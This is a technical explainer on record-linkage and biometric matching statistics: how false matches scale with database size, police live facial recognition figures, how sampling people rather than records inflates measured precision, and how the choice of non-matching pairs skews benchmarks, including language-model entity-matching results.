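Suppose a system compares one query with *N* records of other people and wrongly accepts each with probability *F*. The expected number of false matches is *NF*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of rejecting all the records is (1 − *F*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

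| Records searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

While *NF* is small, the two columns nearly agree, and doubling the pool roughly doubles the chance of a false match. In larger pools that chance levels off just below 100 percent, but the number of false matches keeps growing.

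In biometrics, "false match rate" means the rate per comparison, or *F*, rather than the share of searches or of accepted candidates that are wrong. If a face matcher has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 100,000 strangers' faces has a 63 percent chance of producing a false match. The rate per search is called the false-positive identification rate, which is the share of queries with no true match for which the system returns a candidate. It depends on the size of the pool, so a figure quoted without the pool size is incomplete. In its tests of one-to-many face recognition, NIST (2021) writes the rate as FPIR(*N*, *T*), where *N* is the number of people enrolled and *T* is the threshold.

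### Why the threshold has to rise

The best-scoring wrong candidate tends to score higher in a larger pool, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. The true match's score does not depend on the size of the pool, so the gap between the two scores tends to shrink as the pool grows.

Suppose non-match scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while match scores have a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation. The table gives the median score of the best non-match, the threshold that keeps the chance of a false match at 1 percent, and the share of true matches that reach that threshold.

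| Records searched | Best non-match (median) | Threshold for a 1% risk | True matches above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 4.26 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 3.81 | 4.75 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 4.35 | 5.20 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.83 | 5.61 | 65% |

A developer who tunes the system on 1,000 records would choose a threshold of 4.26. At that threshold *F* is about 1 in 100,000, so in a pool of a million a search would return ten false matches on average. Raising the threshold to 5.61 brings the risk back to 1 percent but loses about a third of the true matches.

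Returning only the top candidate does not solve the problem, because a non-match can outrank the true match. A true match that scores 4.5 has a 0.3 percent chance of being outranked by at least one non-match among 1,000 records, and a 97 percent chance among a million.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports measurements of this trade-off. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The laboratory later compared the recorded video with a watchlist of roughly 180,000 custody photographs, adding the volunteers' photographs to measure recall and leaving them out to measure false alerts.

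| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts with 180,000 photographs | Expected with 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |

The figures in the last column were calculated, because the laboratory tested only the full watchlist. It assumed that a watchlist one-tenth the size would produce one-tenth as many false alerts.

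Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts, so a watchlist ten times larger needs a threshold about 12 points higher to keep the false alert rate the same. A police force that accepted one false alert per 830 faces could use a threshold of 45 with 18,000 photographs on its watchlist. With 180,000 photographs, it would need a threshold of about 57, and the share of people recognised would fall from 94 to about 88 percent.

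The loss can be much smaller if a system separates matches from non-matches well. In NIST's tests of iris recognition, one matcher searched for people among 500,000 others using images of both eyes. It missed 0.51 percent of true matches when the threshold allowed a false-positive identification rate of 1 percent, and 0.61 percent when the threshold allowed a rate of 0.1 percent.

### Queries with no match to find

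Many searches look for someone who is not in the pool. For a system that returns at most one candidate per query, let π now be the query match rate rather than the prevalence among pairs. Among queries with a true match, let *R* be the share for which the system returns that match, and let *W*, the wrong-match rate, be the share for which it returns someone else. Let *I* be the false-positive identification rate.

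Among all queries, a share π*R* get the right candidate. A share π*W* have a match in the pool but get the wrong candidate, and a share (1 − π)*I* have no match but get a candidate anyway. Precision is therefore

π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*I*)

Suppose *R* is 85 percent, *W* is 2 percent and *I* is 5 percent. The pool and the threshold stay the same, and only the query match rate changes.

| Query match rate | Precision |
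|---|---|
| 100% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 64.4% |
| 1% | 14.6% |

A test in which every query has a match measures only the top row and gives no information about *I*. This matters for many applications, including attempts to use language models to link accounts across two sites, since many people who use one site have no account on the other.

How a larger pool affects precision depends on whose records are added. Suppose queries come at random from a town of a million people, *F* is 1 in 10 million and the system finds 90 percent of true matches. If the pool contains 10,000 of the townspeople, the query match rate is 1 percent, *I* is 0.1 percent and precision is about 90 percent. Now suppose the pool grows to 500,000 records, which raises *I* to about 5 percent. If the new records belong to people in the town, the query match rate rises to 50 percent and precision stays around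 90 percent or rises slightly. If they all belong to people elsewhere who will never be the subject of a query, the query match rate stays at 1 percent and precision falls to roughly 15 percent.

### Face searches by police

London's police forces have published enough figures to compare these quantities in practice. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the system falsely alerted on ten people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5 percent.

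A newer log, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. Nearly all the watchlists had between about 17,000 and 19,000 entries. The entries add up to about 2,900 alerts from 4.6 million faces, with 17 confirmed false alerts. Those 17 errors give three very different rates:

| Denominator | False alerts |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between a face and a watchlist entry | about 1 in 5 billion |
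| Faces scanned | about 1 in 270,000 |
| Alerts | about 1 in 170 |

The last row implies a precision of 99.4 percent. The log also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were wrong, precision would be about 98 percent. Recall is unknown because nobody counted the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

Precision was high because true alerts were much more common than false ones, with about one true alert for every 1,600 faces and one false alert for every 270,000. Police guidance cited by the National Physical Laboratory suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 faces in most operations. At that limit, with the same number of true alerts, precision would be only 38 percent.

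Two trials with similar false-alert rates show how much precision depends on the query match rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) describes a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the force made 173 arrests with one false alert. If each arrest followed a separate true alert, precision was at least 99.4 percent.

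British Transport Police (2026) began a trial of facial recognition cameras at London railway stations in February 2026. By June, the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Precision was therefore zero by then. The total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

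One false alert in each place is too few to show that the false-alert rates were equal. But the difference in precision came from the true alerts, which were frequent in Croydon and absent at the stations. The choice of watchlist and location is a likely reason. The Croydon cameras were in a crime hotspot, and many of the people arrested had committed their offences locally. The railway watchlist, according to Transport for London, covered serious and high-harm offences, and the stations' passengers come from a much wider area.

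The Metropolitan Police figures come from fairly small watchlists. Suppose the force had used a watchlist 100 times larger in 2026 at the same threshold, and none of the added people had walked past a camera. If false alerts had grown in proportion to the watchlist, they would have risen from 17 to 1,700, and precision would have fallen to about 63 percent.

### When comparisons are not independent

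The formula 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N* assumes that comparisons are independent and all have the same chance of error. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions. The chance of error varies from person to person, since someone called John Smith resembles hundreds of records, while someone with a rare name may resemble none. Errors are also linked, because a watchlist may contain several photographs of one person, and a passer-by who looks like one of them probably looks like the others.

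False alerts can fall unevenly across people. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, a threshold of 45 produced 48 false alerts, from 27 of the 401 volunteers. If the alerts had fallen on volunteers at random, about 45 people would have had at least one. At a threshold of 55, three people accounted for all seven false alerts. The false-alert rate at a threshold of 45 also differed between groups, at 5.0 percent for Black women and zero for White women. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 figures involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, though the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

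The expected number of false matches is *NF* however the errors cluster, as long as *F* is the average over the comparisons the system actually makes. The expected counts of false positives in the duplicate table therefore don't require the errors to be independent.

The chance of at least one false match does change, and it can be much lower than the formula predicts. Suppose 1 percent of queries have a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest never produce a false match, so the average is still 1 in 100,000. In a pool of 100,000 records, the formula gives each query a 63 percent chance of a false match. The real figure is 1 percent, because all the errors fall on a few queries that each return about 100 wrong candidates. A system that returns only its best candidate would then give far fewer wrong answers than the formula suggests, but the same people would get wrong answers repeatedly.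 Whatever the dependence, the chance can never exceed *NF*.

*F* itself can change as the pool grows, which is a more serious problem for extrapolation. Suppose ten towns each have a register of 1,000 records, and people in different towns never resemble one another. Combining the registers would produce 50 false positives rather than the 500 in the earlier table, and precision would stay at 95 percent. False positives grow quadratically only if the new records resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resembled each other.

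Growth can also raise *F*. A register that expands within one town adds the parents, children and twins of people it already contains. NIST tests iris matchers separately on images of twins, because researchers have found that the traditional matching method scores twins' irises as slightly more alike than strangers'. The effect is much stronger for at least some newer methods that use deep learning.

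## Why testing on a random sample of records overstates precision

A matching system's precision tends to fall as its database grows, so it tends to rise when evaluators cut the database down to a sample small enough to check by hand. How much it rises depends on whether they sample pairs, records or people.

### Drawing pairs, records or people

At its middle threshold, the town library's system accepted 60 pairs, 40 of them correct and 20 false. Each accepted pair is called a link. Suppose the librarian has time to check only a tenth of the register.

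She could check a random tenth of the links. On average she would find four correct links and two false ones, giving an estimated precision of about 67 percent, which matches the true figure. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues call human review of candidate pairs the de facto gold standard for evaluating record linkage in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026). Measuring recall this way is harder, because the missed matches are scattered among hundreds of thousands of rejected pairs.

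She could instead draw 100 of the 1,000 records and keep only the links between two drawn records. Each record has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, so any link, correct or false, has about a 1 in 100 chance of being kept. Precision is again right on average, but more than half of such samples would contain no links.

She could instead draw 95 of the 950 people and collect all their records. This sample keeps every correct link for the people she draws, because a correct link joins two records of the same person. It keeps a false link, which joins records of two different people, only if she draws both of them.

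| What she draws | Correct links expected | False links expected | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the links | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| A tenth of the records | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| A tenth of the people, with all their records | 4 | 0.2 | 95% |

Builders of test sets often sample people, because even a modest number of people yields many matches. A common variant is to draw records at random and then add all the other records of the same people. This produces a sample of people rather than of records, and someone with ten records is about ten times as likely to appear in it as someone with one.

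### Why false links disappear

Suppose evaluators keep each entity, with all its records, with probability *s*. If the full database has *TP* correct links and *FP* false ones, the sample will contain about *s* × *TP* correct links and *s*² × *FP* false ones. Dividing through by *s* gives

measured precision ≈ *TP* / (*TP* + *s* × *FP*)

The next table applies this formula to three systems with different levels of true precision.

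| Share of entities kept | True precision 90% | True precision 52% | True precision 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 68.4% | 18.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.9% | 91.5% | 52.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

In the bottom row, a system that gets 10% of its links right looks almost as good as one that gets 90% right.

The systems have the same recall and false-positive rates in the sample as in the full database, and only the prevalence of matches differs. The sample keeps a share *s* of the matching pairs but only *s*² of the non-matching pairs, so the odds that a pair matches rise by a factor of 1/*s*. In principle, an evaluator could correct for this by multiplying the measured odds by *s*. In the library's sample, odds of 20 to 1 would become 2 to 1, a precision of 67 percent. But a small sample often contains no false links, and then the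 corrected precision is still 100 percent.

The formula assumes that evaluators draw each entity regardless of which others it resembles. If the librarian drew whole households, Margaret Ellis and her daughter would enter the sample together, and a false link between them would be as likely to remain in the sample as a correct one.

Evaluators can also overstate precision when they deliberately choose a group to test. Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, discuss measuring precision for a subgroup, such as inventors of one ethnicity. Discarding everyone else's records first would leave out every false link between the subgroup and the rest of the database. They recommend keeping the full database and counting all the links that involve anyone in the subgroup.

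It can be hard to tell whether a sample consists of records or of people. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of grouping linked records, partly on laboratory data from South Africa's national HIV cohort. About 85 percent of the cohort's records lack a unique identifier. Someone might measure precision using only the other 15 percent. If identifiers were missing at random from one visit to the next, those records would be a sample of records, and the measured precision would be right on average. If some patients had an identifier on every record and others on none, they would be a sample of people, and a true precision of 80 percent would be measured as about 96 percent.

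### An experiment with a known answer

Binette and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 synthetic records with names and dates of birth, some with errors. Of the 9,000 invented people, 8,000 had one record and 1,000 had two. A deliberately crude matcher linked two records if they agreed on year of birth and on at least two of first name, last name and day of birth. On the full dataset, its precision was 52 percent and its recall 83 percent.

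In each of 5,000 runs, they drew 200 records at random, added any other records of the same people, and calculated precision from the links within that set. Every estimate was above 80 percent, most were close to 100 percent, and more than half were exactly 100 percent.

The precision and recall figures imply about 830 correct links and 770 false ones in the full dataset. If the false links are spread evenly across records, a typical sample contains about 33 correct links and fewer than one false link.

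Binette and colleagues ran a larger simulation with data from PatentsView, a public database that uses software to group US patents by inventor. They treated the existing groups as the truth, then introduced errors by moving 5, 10 or 20 percent of the records, chosen at random, into other inventors' groups. (Their text gives the highest rate as 25 percent, but their tables give 20, which fits the results better.) The usual calculation overstated precision by about 10, 20 and 37 percentage points respectively.

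These errors were practically the same with 100, 200 or 400 sampled inventors, because nearly every sample gave a precision close to 100 percent. PatentsView contains millions of inventors, so *s* is close to zero for all three sample sizes.

### The patent database's real precision

A 2021 technical report on PatentsView gave nearly perfect precision and recall on its test sets, but the team working with the data saw lower accuracy in practice. To find out how much lower, Binette and colleagues had two staff members each work out the full patent histories of the same 100 inventors. The researchers also re-analysed two older test sets with a corrected method.

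| Test set | Corrected precision | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inventors, first staff member | 88% | 95% |
| 100 inventors, second staff member | 87% | 96% |
| 6,023 Israeli inventors | 79% | 94% |
| 95 US inventors | 91% | 91% |

Uncorrected precision was close to 100 percent on every test set. The corrected figures differ partly because the sets cover different periods and kinds of inventor. Standard errors for precision were around 3 percentage points, except for the Israeli set, for which the method could not estimate one. That set counts as a single sampled block of inventors, so its figure represents the whole database only if Israeli inventors are typical of it.

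In 2024, Binette and colleagues used an enlarged set of 400 inventors to evaluate 18 releases of the PatentsView data, published between 2017 and 2023. Estimated precision was generally lower than recall. This surprised them, because PatentsView had aimed for higher precision than recall, and three of them had worked on it directly. A team relying on the uncorrected figures would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

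### Why recall survives and F1 does not

Recall depends only on matching pairs, and sampling a person includes all of that person's matching pairs, even those the system missed. Correct links and missed matches are therefore both sampled with probability *s*, which cancels when recall is calculated. In the patent simulation, the average error in uncorrected recall was at most a quarter of a percentage point.

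The errors in that simulation fell on records at random, which was favourable to recall in one respect. A sample drawn by record contains too many people with long histories. If a system often splits those histories into several groups, the uncorrected estimate of recall will be too low, and evaluators will need to give those people less weight to correct it.

F1 combines a recall estimate that is nearly correct with a precision estimate that is almost always close to 100 percent. It therefore rises when a system finds more matches but barely falls when the system makes false links. The table shows this effect at the library's three thresholds. Its last two columns give the average results to expect if the librarian sampled 2 percent of the people.

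| Threshold | True precision | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 96% | 0.66 | 99.9% | 0.67 |
| Middle | 67% | 0.73 | 99.0% | 0.88 |
| Low | 20% | 0.33 | 92.6% | 0.94 |

The measured F1 is highest at the low threshold, where four of every five links are wrong. The same reversal can happen when researchers compare systems, and Binette and colleagues warn that such a test can make them confident in the worse one.

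### Counting the links that leave the sample

The usual calculation leaves out most of what the reviewers have learned. Once they have found all of a person's records, they know that a link from any of them to any record outside that set is false. Binette and colleagues point out that if a person has 10 records in a database of 1,000,010, identifying those 10 settles 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones.

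The corrected estimator uses the false links between sampled people and everyone else. Here, a link means any pair of records that the system has put in the same group, including pairs joined through a third record. When evaluators draw records at random, the method works as follows:

1. For each drawn record, find every record in the database that belongs to the same person. Let *m* be the number of records found.
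2. Count the links between two of that person's own records. These links are correct, and *C* is their number.
3. Count the links between that person's records and anyone else's. These links are false, and *L* is their number.
4. Divide both *C* and *L*/2 by *m*.
5. Add up the results for all the people drawn and calculate

precision ≈ sum of *C*/*m* / sum of (*C* + *L*/2)/*m*

Dividing by *m* corrects for the sampling, in which a person with ten records was ten times as likely to be drawn as a person with one. If the evaluators had given each person an equal chance of being drawn, they would not need to divide by *m*.

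False links get half weight because each one joins records of two different people, while a correct link joins records of one person. Going through the whole database person by person would therefore count each correct link once and each false link twice. In a small sample where everyone has the same chance *s* of being selected, a correct link appears with probability *s* and a false link with probability of about 2*s*, because selecting either person is enough to include it.

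Suppose reviewers draw four inventors. The system has put all five of Adams's patents in one group, with nobody else's. It has grouped Baker's four patents with two by another Baker, which makes eight false links. It has put each of Clark's two patents in a group by itself. It has grouped Davis's only patent with three by another Davis.

| Inventor | Records (*m*) | Correct links (*C*) | False links (*L*) | *C*/*m* | (*L*/2)/*m* |
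|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Baker | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Clark | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Davis | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 16 | 11 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The estimated precision is 3.5/(3.5 + 2.5), or 58 percent. The usual calculation would give 100 percent, because no false link joins two of the four sampled inventors. If we counted the outside links but didn't divide by *m*, we would get 16/21.5, or 74 percent, because Adams and Baker would have too much influence.

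A ratio of two sample averages is slightly biased in small samples, so Binette and colleagues add a correction, which raises the estimate here to 60 percent. With only four inventors, their formula for the standard error gives 23 percentage points, so we can conclude little from this sample except that a problem exists.

The method works well with larger samples. In the synthetic-record experiment, the corrected estimates from the same 5,000 samples centred on the true 52 percent. The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the patent simulation, in percentage points.

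| Records moved | Usual method, 100 inventors | Usual method, 400 inventors | Corrected, 100 inventors | Corrected, 400 inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 19.5 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 36.6 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

Another method estimates the number of correct links from the sample and divides it by the total number of links in the database, which is known exactly. This method is also nearly unbiased, but its typical error ranged from 12 to 29 points, and it sometimes gave a precision above 100 percent. The half-weight estimator cannot exceed 100 percent because its denominator includes the correct links counted in its numerator.

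### What the method needs

The evaluators need the system's output for the full database, even though they label only a few hundred people. If they give the system only the sampled people's records, there are no links to records outside the sample to count, and the test overstates precision again.

Estimates based on incomplete output are sometimes obviously wrong. ER-Evaluation's *Estimating Performance*, a guide to free software for these calculations, includes a demonstration that uses only part of the PatentsView output. It estimates the share of predicted groups that exactly match a real inventor's record at 159 percent for one release and 196 percent for another. For the first release, it estimates pairwise precision at 57 percent, which looks plausible, so a user who saw only that figure would have no warning that the data were incomplete.

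The labels also have to be right. The PatentsView reviewers started from the system's own groups, removed patents that didn't belong, and searched for missing ones under similar names. When they found no errors, they assumed the system was correct. Binette and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the estimates slightly optimistic. For example, if reviewers overlooked a fifth of the false links, a true precision of 85 percent would be estimated at about 88 percent. The two staff members' similar estimates, 88 and 87 percent, don't rule this out, because both started from the same groups and may have missed the same errors.

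The 2024 paper adds automatic checks on the labels. For example, a reviewer cannot remove a patent from a group that never contained it, and a patent that looks nothing like the inventor's others is checked again. These checks catch careless errors, but they cannot determine whether two similar careers belong to one person. Binette and colleagues suggest asking the inventors.

Good labels can be reused when the system changes. *ABCDE* (2024), a paper on comparing different groupings of the same items, cautions that results from a small hand-sorted set may not extrapolate to the whole population, for example when groups are wrongly merged. Counting outside links reduces this problem. If a new version of the system merges a sampled inventor with a stranger, the existing labels are enough to show that the links are false, even if nobody had compared the two.

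### When a few entities hold most of the links

Testing on a random sample of records is least reliable when some entities have far more records than others. The number of links in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so wrongly merging two large groups even once can determine the precision of the whole database.

Suppose 100,000 inventors have three patents each, and two others with the same name have 500 each. The system merges those two and makes no other mistakes. The merger creates 250,000 false links, against 549,500 correct links in the whole database, so precision is 69 percent. If evaluators draw 400 inventors with equal chances, they have less than a 1 percent chance of including either of the merged inventors, so nearly every sample will give a precision of 100 percent.

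Drawing 400 records instead gives a 74 percent chance of including at least one namesake. Samples that include a namesake once give an estimate of about 72 percent, and those that include one twice give about 64 percent. The remaining quarter of samples still give 100 percent, with a standard error of zero, because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample and these samples have none.

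Binette and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation based on two historical versions of the PatentsView groups. Drawing inventors with equal chances gave substantially biased estimates of precision, while drawing records gave almost no bias. They therefore advise against drawing inventors with equal chances for data of this kind. However, drawing records brings in few inventors with only one or two patents, so it is less suitable for estimating the share of groups that are exactly right, a measure that gives every group equal weight.

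They also tested how many people an evaluator needs to sample when entities are small. They used the same 10,000 synthetic records and a better matcher, which linked two records if they agreed on at least four of five fields and had 91 percent precision and 97 percent recall. The typical error in estimated precision was 4.7 percentage points with 200 draws, 3.5 with 400 and 2.4 with 800. For comparison, someone who assumed 100 percent precision without checking would be wrong by 9 points.

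With 200 draws, the 95 percent confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value much less often than they should have, partly because some samples included no errors of one kind. With 400 draws, they contained it at least 90 percent of the time, and with 800 they were about right. According to the ER-Evaluation guide, test sets typically contain 200 to 400 entities, so the confidence intervals in many evaluations may be too narrow.

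Even an accurate estimate applies only to the database as it stood when the system grouped the records. If the database later doubles in size, the old estimate may be too high, and Binette and colleagues leave predicting the new precision to future work.

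## How the choice of non-matching pairs changes the result

Re-weighting a test result for prevalence corrects the number of non-matching pairs but not how hard they are to tell apart. It applies the false-positive rate from the test to every non-matching pair in the population. The corrected precision will therefore be too high if the test's non-matching pairs were all obviously different, and may be far too low if they were all lookalikes.

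### Easy and hard negatives

Researchers often call a non-matching pair a negative. A hard negative looks like a match, as the entries for Margaret Ellis and her daughter do in the town library's register. *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle, 2023) defines easy negatives as non-matching pairs that are less similar than most matching pairs.

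Let *h* be the share of non-matches that are hard. The overall false-positive rate is then a weighted average:

*F* = *h* × *F*(hard) + (1 − *h*) × *F*(easy)

The library's register has 499,450 non-matching pairs. Suppose 400 of them are hard, mostly relatives at one address and people who share a name, and that the system accepts 5 percent of these and none of the others. Then *h*, the share of non-matching pairs that are hard, is about 0.0008, and *F*, the overall false positive rate, is about 0.00004, or 0.004 percent. This gives the same 20 false positives as the library's table of counts, all from the hard pairs, which are fewer than one in a thousand of the non-matching pairs.

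Suppose the librarian now tests the system on the 50 matches and 50 random non-matches. About 96 percent of such tests would contain no hard pair, so their precision would be 100 percent, even after re-weighting. Even 10,000 random non-matches would include only about eight hard ones, and two in three tests of that size would still produce no false positives. Random sampling gives the right *F* on average, but most samples miss the few pairs that cause the errors.

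Testing only the hard pairs would instead make precision look too low. If the librarian combined the 5 percent false-positive rate for those pairs with the prevalence in the whole register, she would calculate a precision of 0.16 percent, when the true figure is 67 percent.

### Measured error rates on easy and hard pairs

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) measured how much the rate varies. The task is to decide whether two company records from US government contract data belong to the same corporate family. The test has three non-matches for every match, and there are three kinds of non-match. The table gives the share of each kind that two methods wrongly accepted. One method compares names by their three-letter sequences, and the other uses a small language model to compare their meanings.

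| Non-matches | Letter sequences | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pairs that blocking would keep together | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Pairs whose names share a distinctive word | 4.6% | 6.5% |

The letter-sequence method had a precision of 89.6 percent and a recall of 67.3 percent. With the same recall and the same number of non-matching pairs, its precision would have been close to 100 percent if all those pairs had been chosen at random, and about 83 percent if the two items in each pair had shared a distinctive word.

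Non-matches can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to names. In an early version of Gupta's benchmark, each match paired a subsidiary with its parent company, while each non-match paired two subsidiaries. Many parents are holding companies that never sell to the government, so the data contained no address for them. A model could separate the two classes by checking whether an address was missing. It reached an F1 of 88 percent on the pairs whose names had nothing in common, without learning anything about ownership. Gupta fixed this by building each non-match from a subsidiary and the parent of a different corporate family.

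In *HELEA* (2026), Jang, Kim and Ko built a test in which nearly all the non-matches are hard to tell from true matches. The task is to link entries in two large databases of facts, such as DBpedia and Wikidata, when they describe the same thing. In a standard test, about 82 percent of the true pairs have identical names, and looking for the same name finds the right entry for 82.5 percent of queries. They kept nearly all of the true pairs and added 15,000 non-matches with shared names, such as a play and a film both called *Romeo and Juliet*. Name matching then had a precision of 44.8 percent and a recall of 82 percent, which implies that it accepted about 99 percent of the non-matches.

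The harder test also reversed the ranking of two more sophisticated methods, BERT-INT and SelfKG. In the standard test, BERT-INT found the right entry for 99.4 percent of queries and SelfKG for 92.0 percent. On the hard pairs, SelfKG had the higher F1, 0.75 against 0.69, although Jang and colleagues had to adapt the two methods to the new task in different ways. Neither score predicts precision in use, because non-matches with shared names make up about half of the test and could be far rarer among the pairs in a real database.

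### A sanctions benchmark with 99 percent F1

The sanctions benchmark from Smith and colleagues is much larger, with 755,540 pairs of records, and comes from real work at OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and related records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' software proposes pairs that may describe the same person or company, and its analysts judge whether they do. In the benchmark, 76.9 percent of the pairs are matches.

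A third of the benchmark's pairs come from a process that produces only matches. For example, a separate record may link a politician to an office. When an analyst merges two records of the politician, the software also merges the matching office records, and each of these mergers adds another match to the benchmark. Without this third, about 65 percent of the benchmark would be matches.

Such a high share of matches makes F1 a weak test of how well a system rejects non-matches. A program that labels every pair a match has an F1 of 87 percent, or about 79 percent without the automatic matches. The table compares this program with the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used and with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published counts.

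| System | F1 | Precision | Recall | Non-matches accepted | Precision at 1 match per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "match" | 87.0% | 76.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 84.5% | 99.4% | 62% | 0.16% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o has the highest F1 of the ten systems tested, but it accepts about 3.9 percent of non-matches. With one match per 1,000 pairs, it would return about 39 wrong pairs for every right one. Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower F1 because it misses more matches, but it would be more precise than GPT-4o in that setting. Cutting GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 3.9 to 0.39 percent would raise its precision there about eightfold. Smith and colleagues suggest that pairwise matching is approaching a practical ceiling, but that may be true only of F1 on these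 pairs.

The 2.5 percent figure may be much too low, because the non-matches in the benchmark are harder than average. They survived blocking, so they tend to share names, nationalities or sanctions programmes. The typical non-matching pair agrees exactly on three fields, compared with four for the typical matching pair. The calculation assumes that all non-matches in the new population would be as hard as those in the benchmark. The next table relaxes this assumption, keeping one match per 1,000 pairs and supposing that GPT-4o never accepts an easy non-match.

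| Share of non-matches as hard as the benchmark's | Overall false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.39% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.039% | 72% |

The same test result is therefore compatible with a precision of 2.5 percent or 72 percent at the same prevalence. Which is more realistic depends on whether the rate of one match per 1,000 pairs applies before or after blocking. When a bank screens its customers against a sanctions list, nearly all the candidates left after blocking might be innocent people who share a name with someone on the list. If the rate applies to those candidates, the top row would be the best guide. If it applies to all possible pairs of a customer and a listed person, most non-matches are easy to rule out and one of the lower rows is more realistic.

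The false-positive rates also depend on settings that suited the benchmark. The standard prompt instructed the language models to look for contradictions between the records and to answer "match" if they found none. That is sensible when three pairs in four are matches. But the typical record has only five fields filled in, so the records of two strangers who share a common name may not contradict each other. With a prompt that required positive evidence, the models would probably accept fewer non-matches and miss more matches. The rule-based matcher used a threshold of only 0.15, because OpenSanctions preferred to catch nearly every match and let analysts reject the false ones.

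Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be correct answers, since analysts sometimes had to judge from incomplete evidence. If they labelled 1 percent of the pairs as non-matches when they were really matches, the 3.9 percent could change substantially. The language models may also have seen the sources in training, since most are public, and this could shift the result in the other direction.

Smith and colleagues limit their claims to pairwise matching and do not offer the 99 percent as a forecast for live screening. They leave out the speed of real-time screening, deliberate evasion and the grouping of records. They argue that raising F1 from 91 to 99 percent would save analysts many hours of reviewing false positives. The false-positive rates support this, since on the same pairs GPT-4o would pass on about one-sixteenth as many non-matches as the old matcher. However, analysts could still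 spend most of their time on wrong candidates.

### A balanced test with random non-matches

A much easier test can make a simple method look as good as a language model. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) used a long-standing matching benchmark, the product catalogues of two retailers, Abt and Buy. Shrestha combined the 1,097 known matches with the same number of random non-matches.

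| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the words in product names | 99.4% | 91.0% | 0.950 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.9% | 90.2% | 0.948 |

These figures imply that word overlap accepted six of the 1,097 non-matches and GPT-4o-mini accepted one. The full catalogues contain 1,081 and 1,092 products, which make about 1.18 million pairs. If the random non-matches are representative of all those pairs, word overlap would produce about 6,450 false positives and its precision would be 13 percent. The same calculation gives 48 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but that estimate depends on a single false positive.

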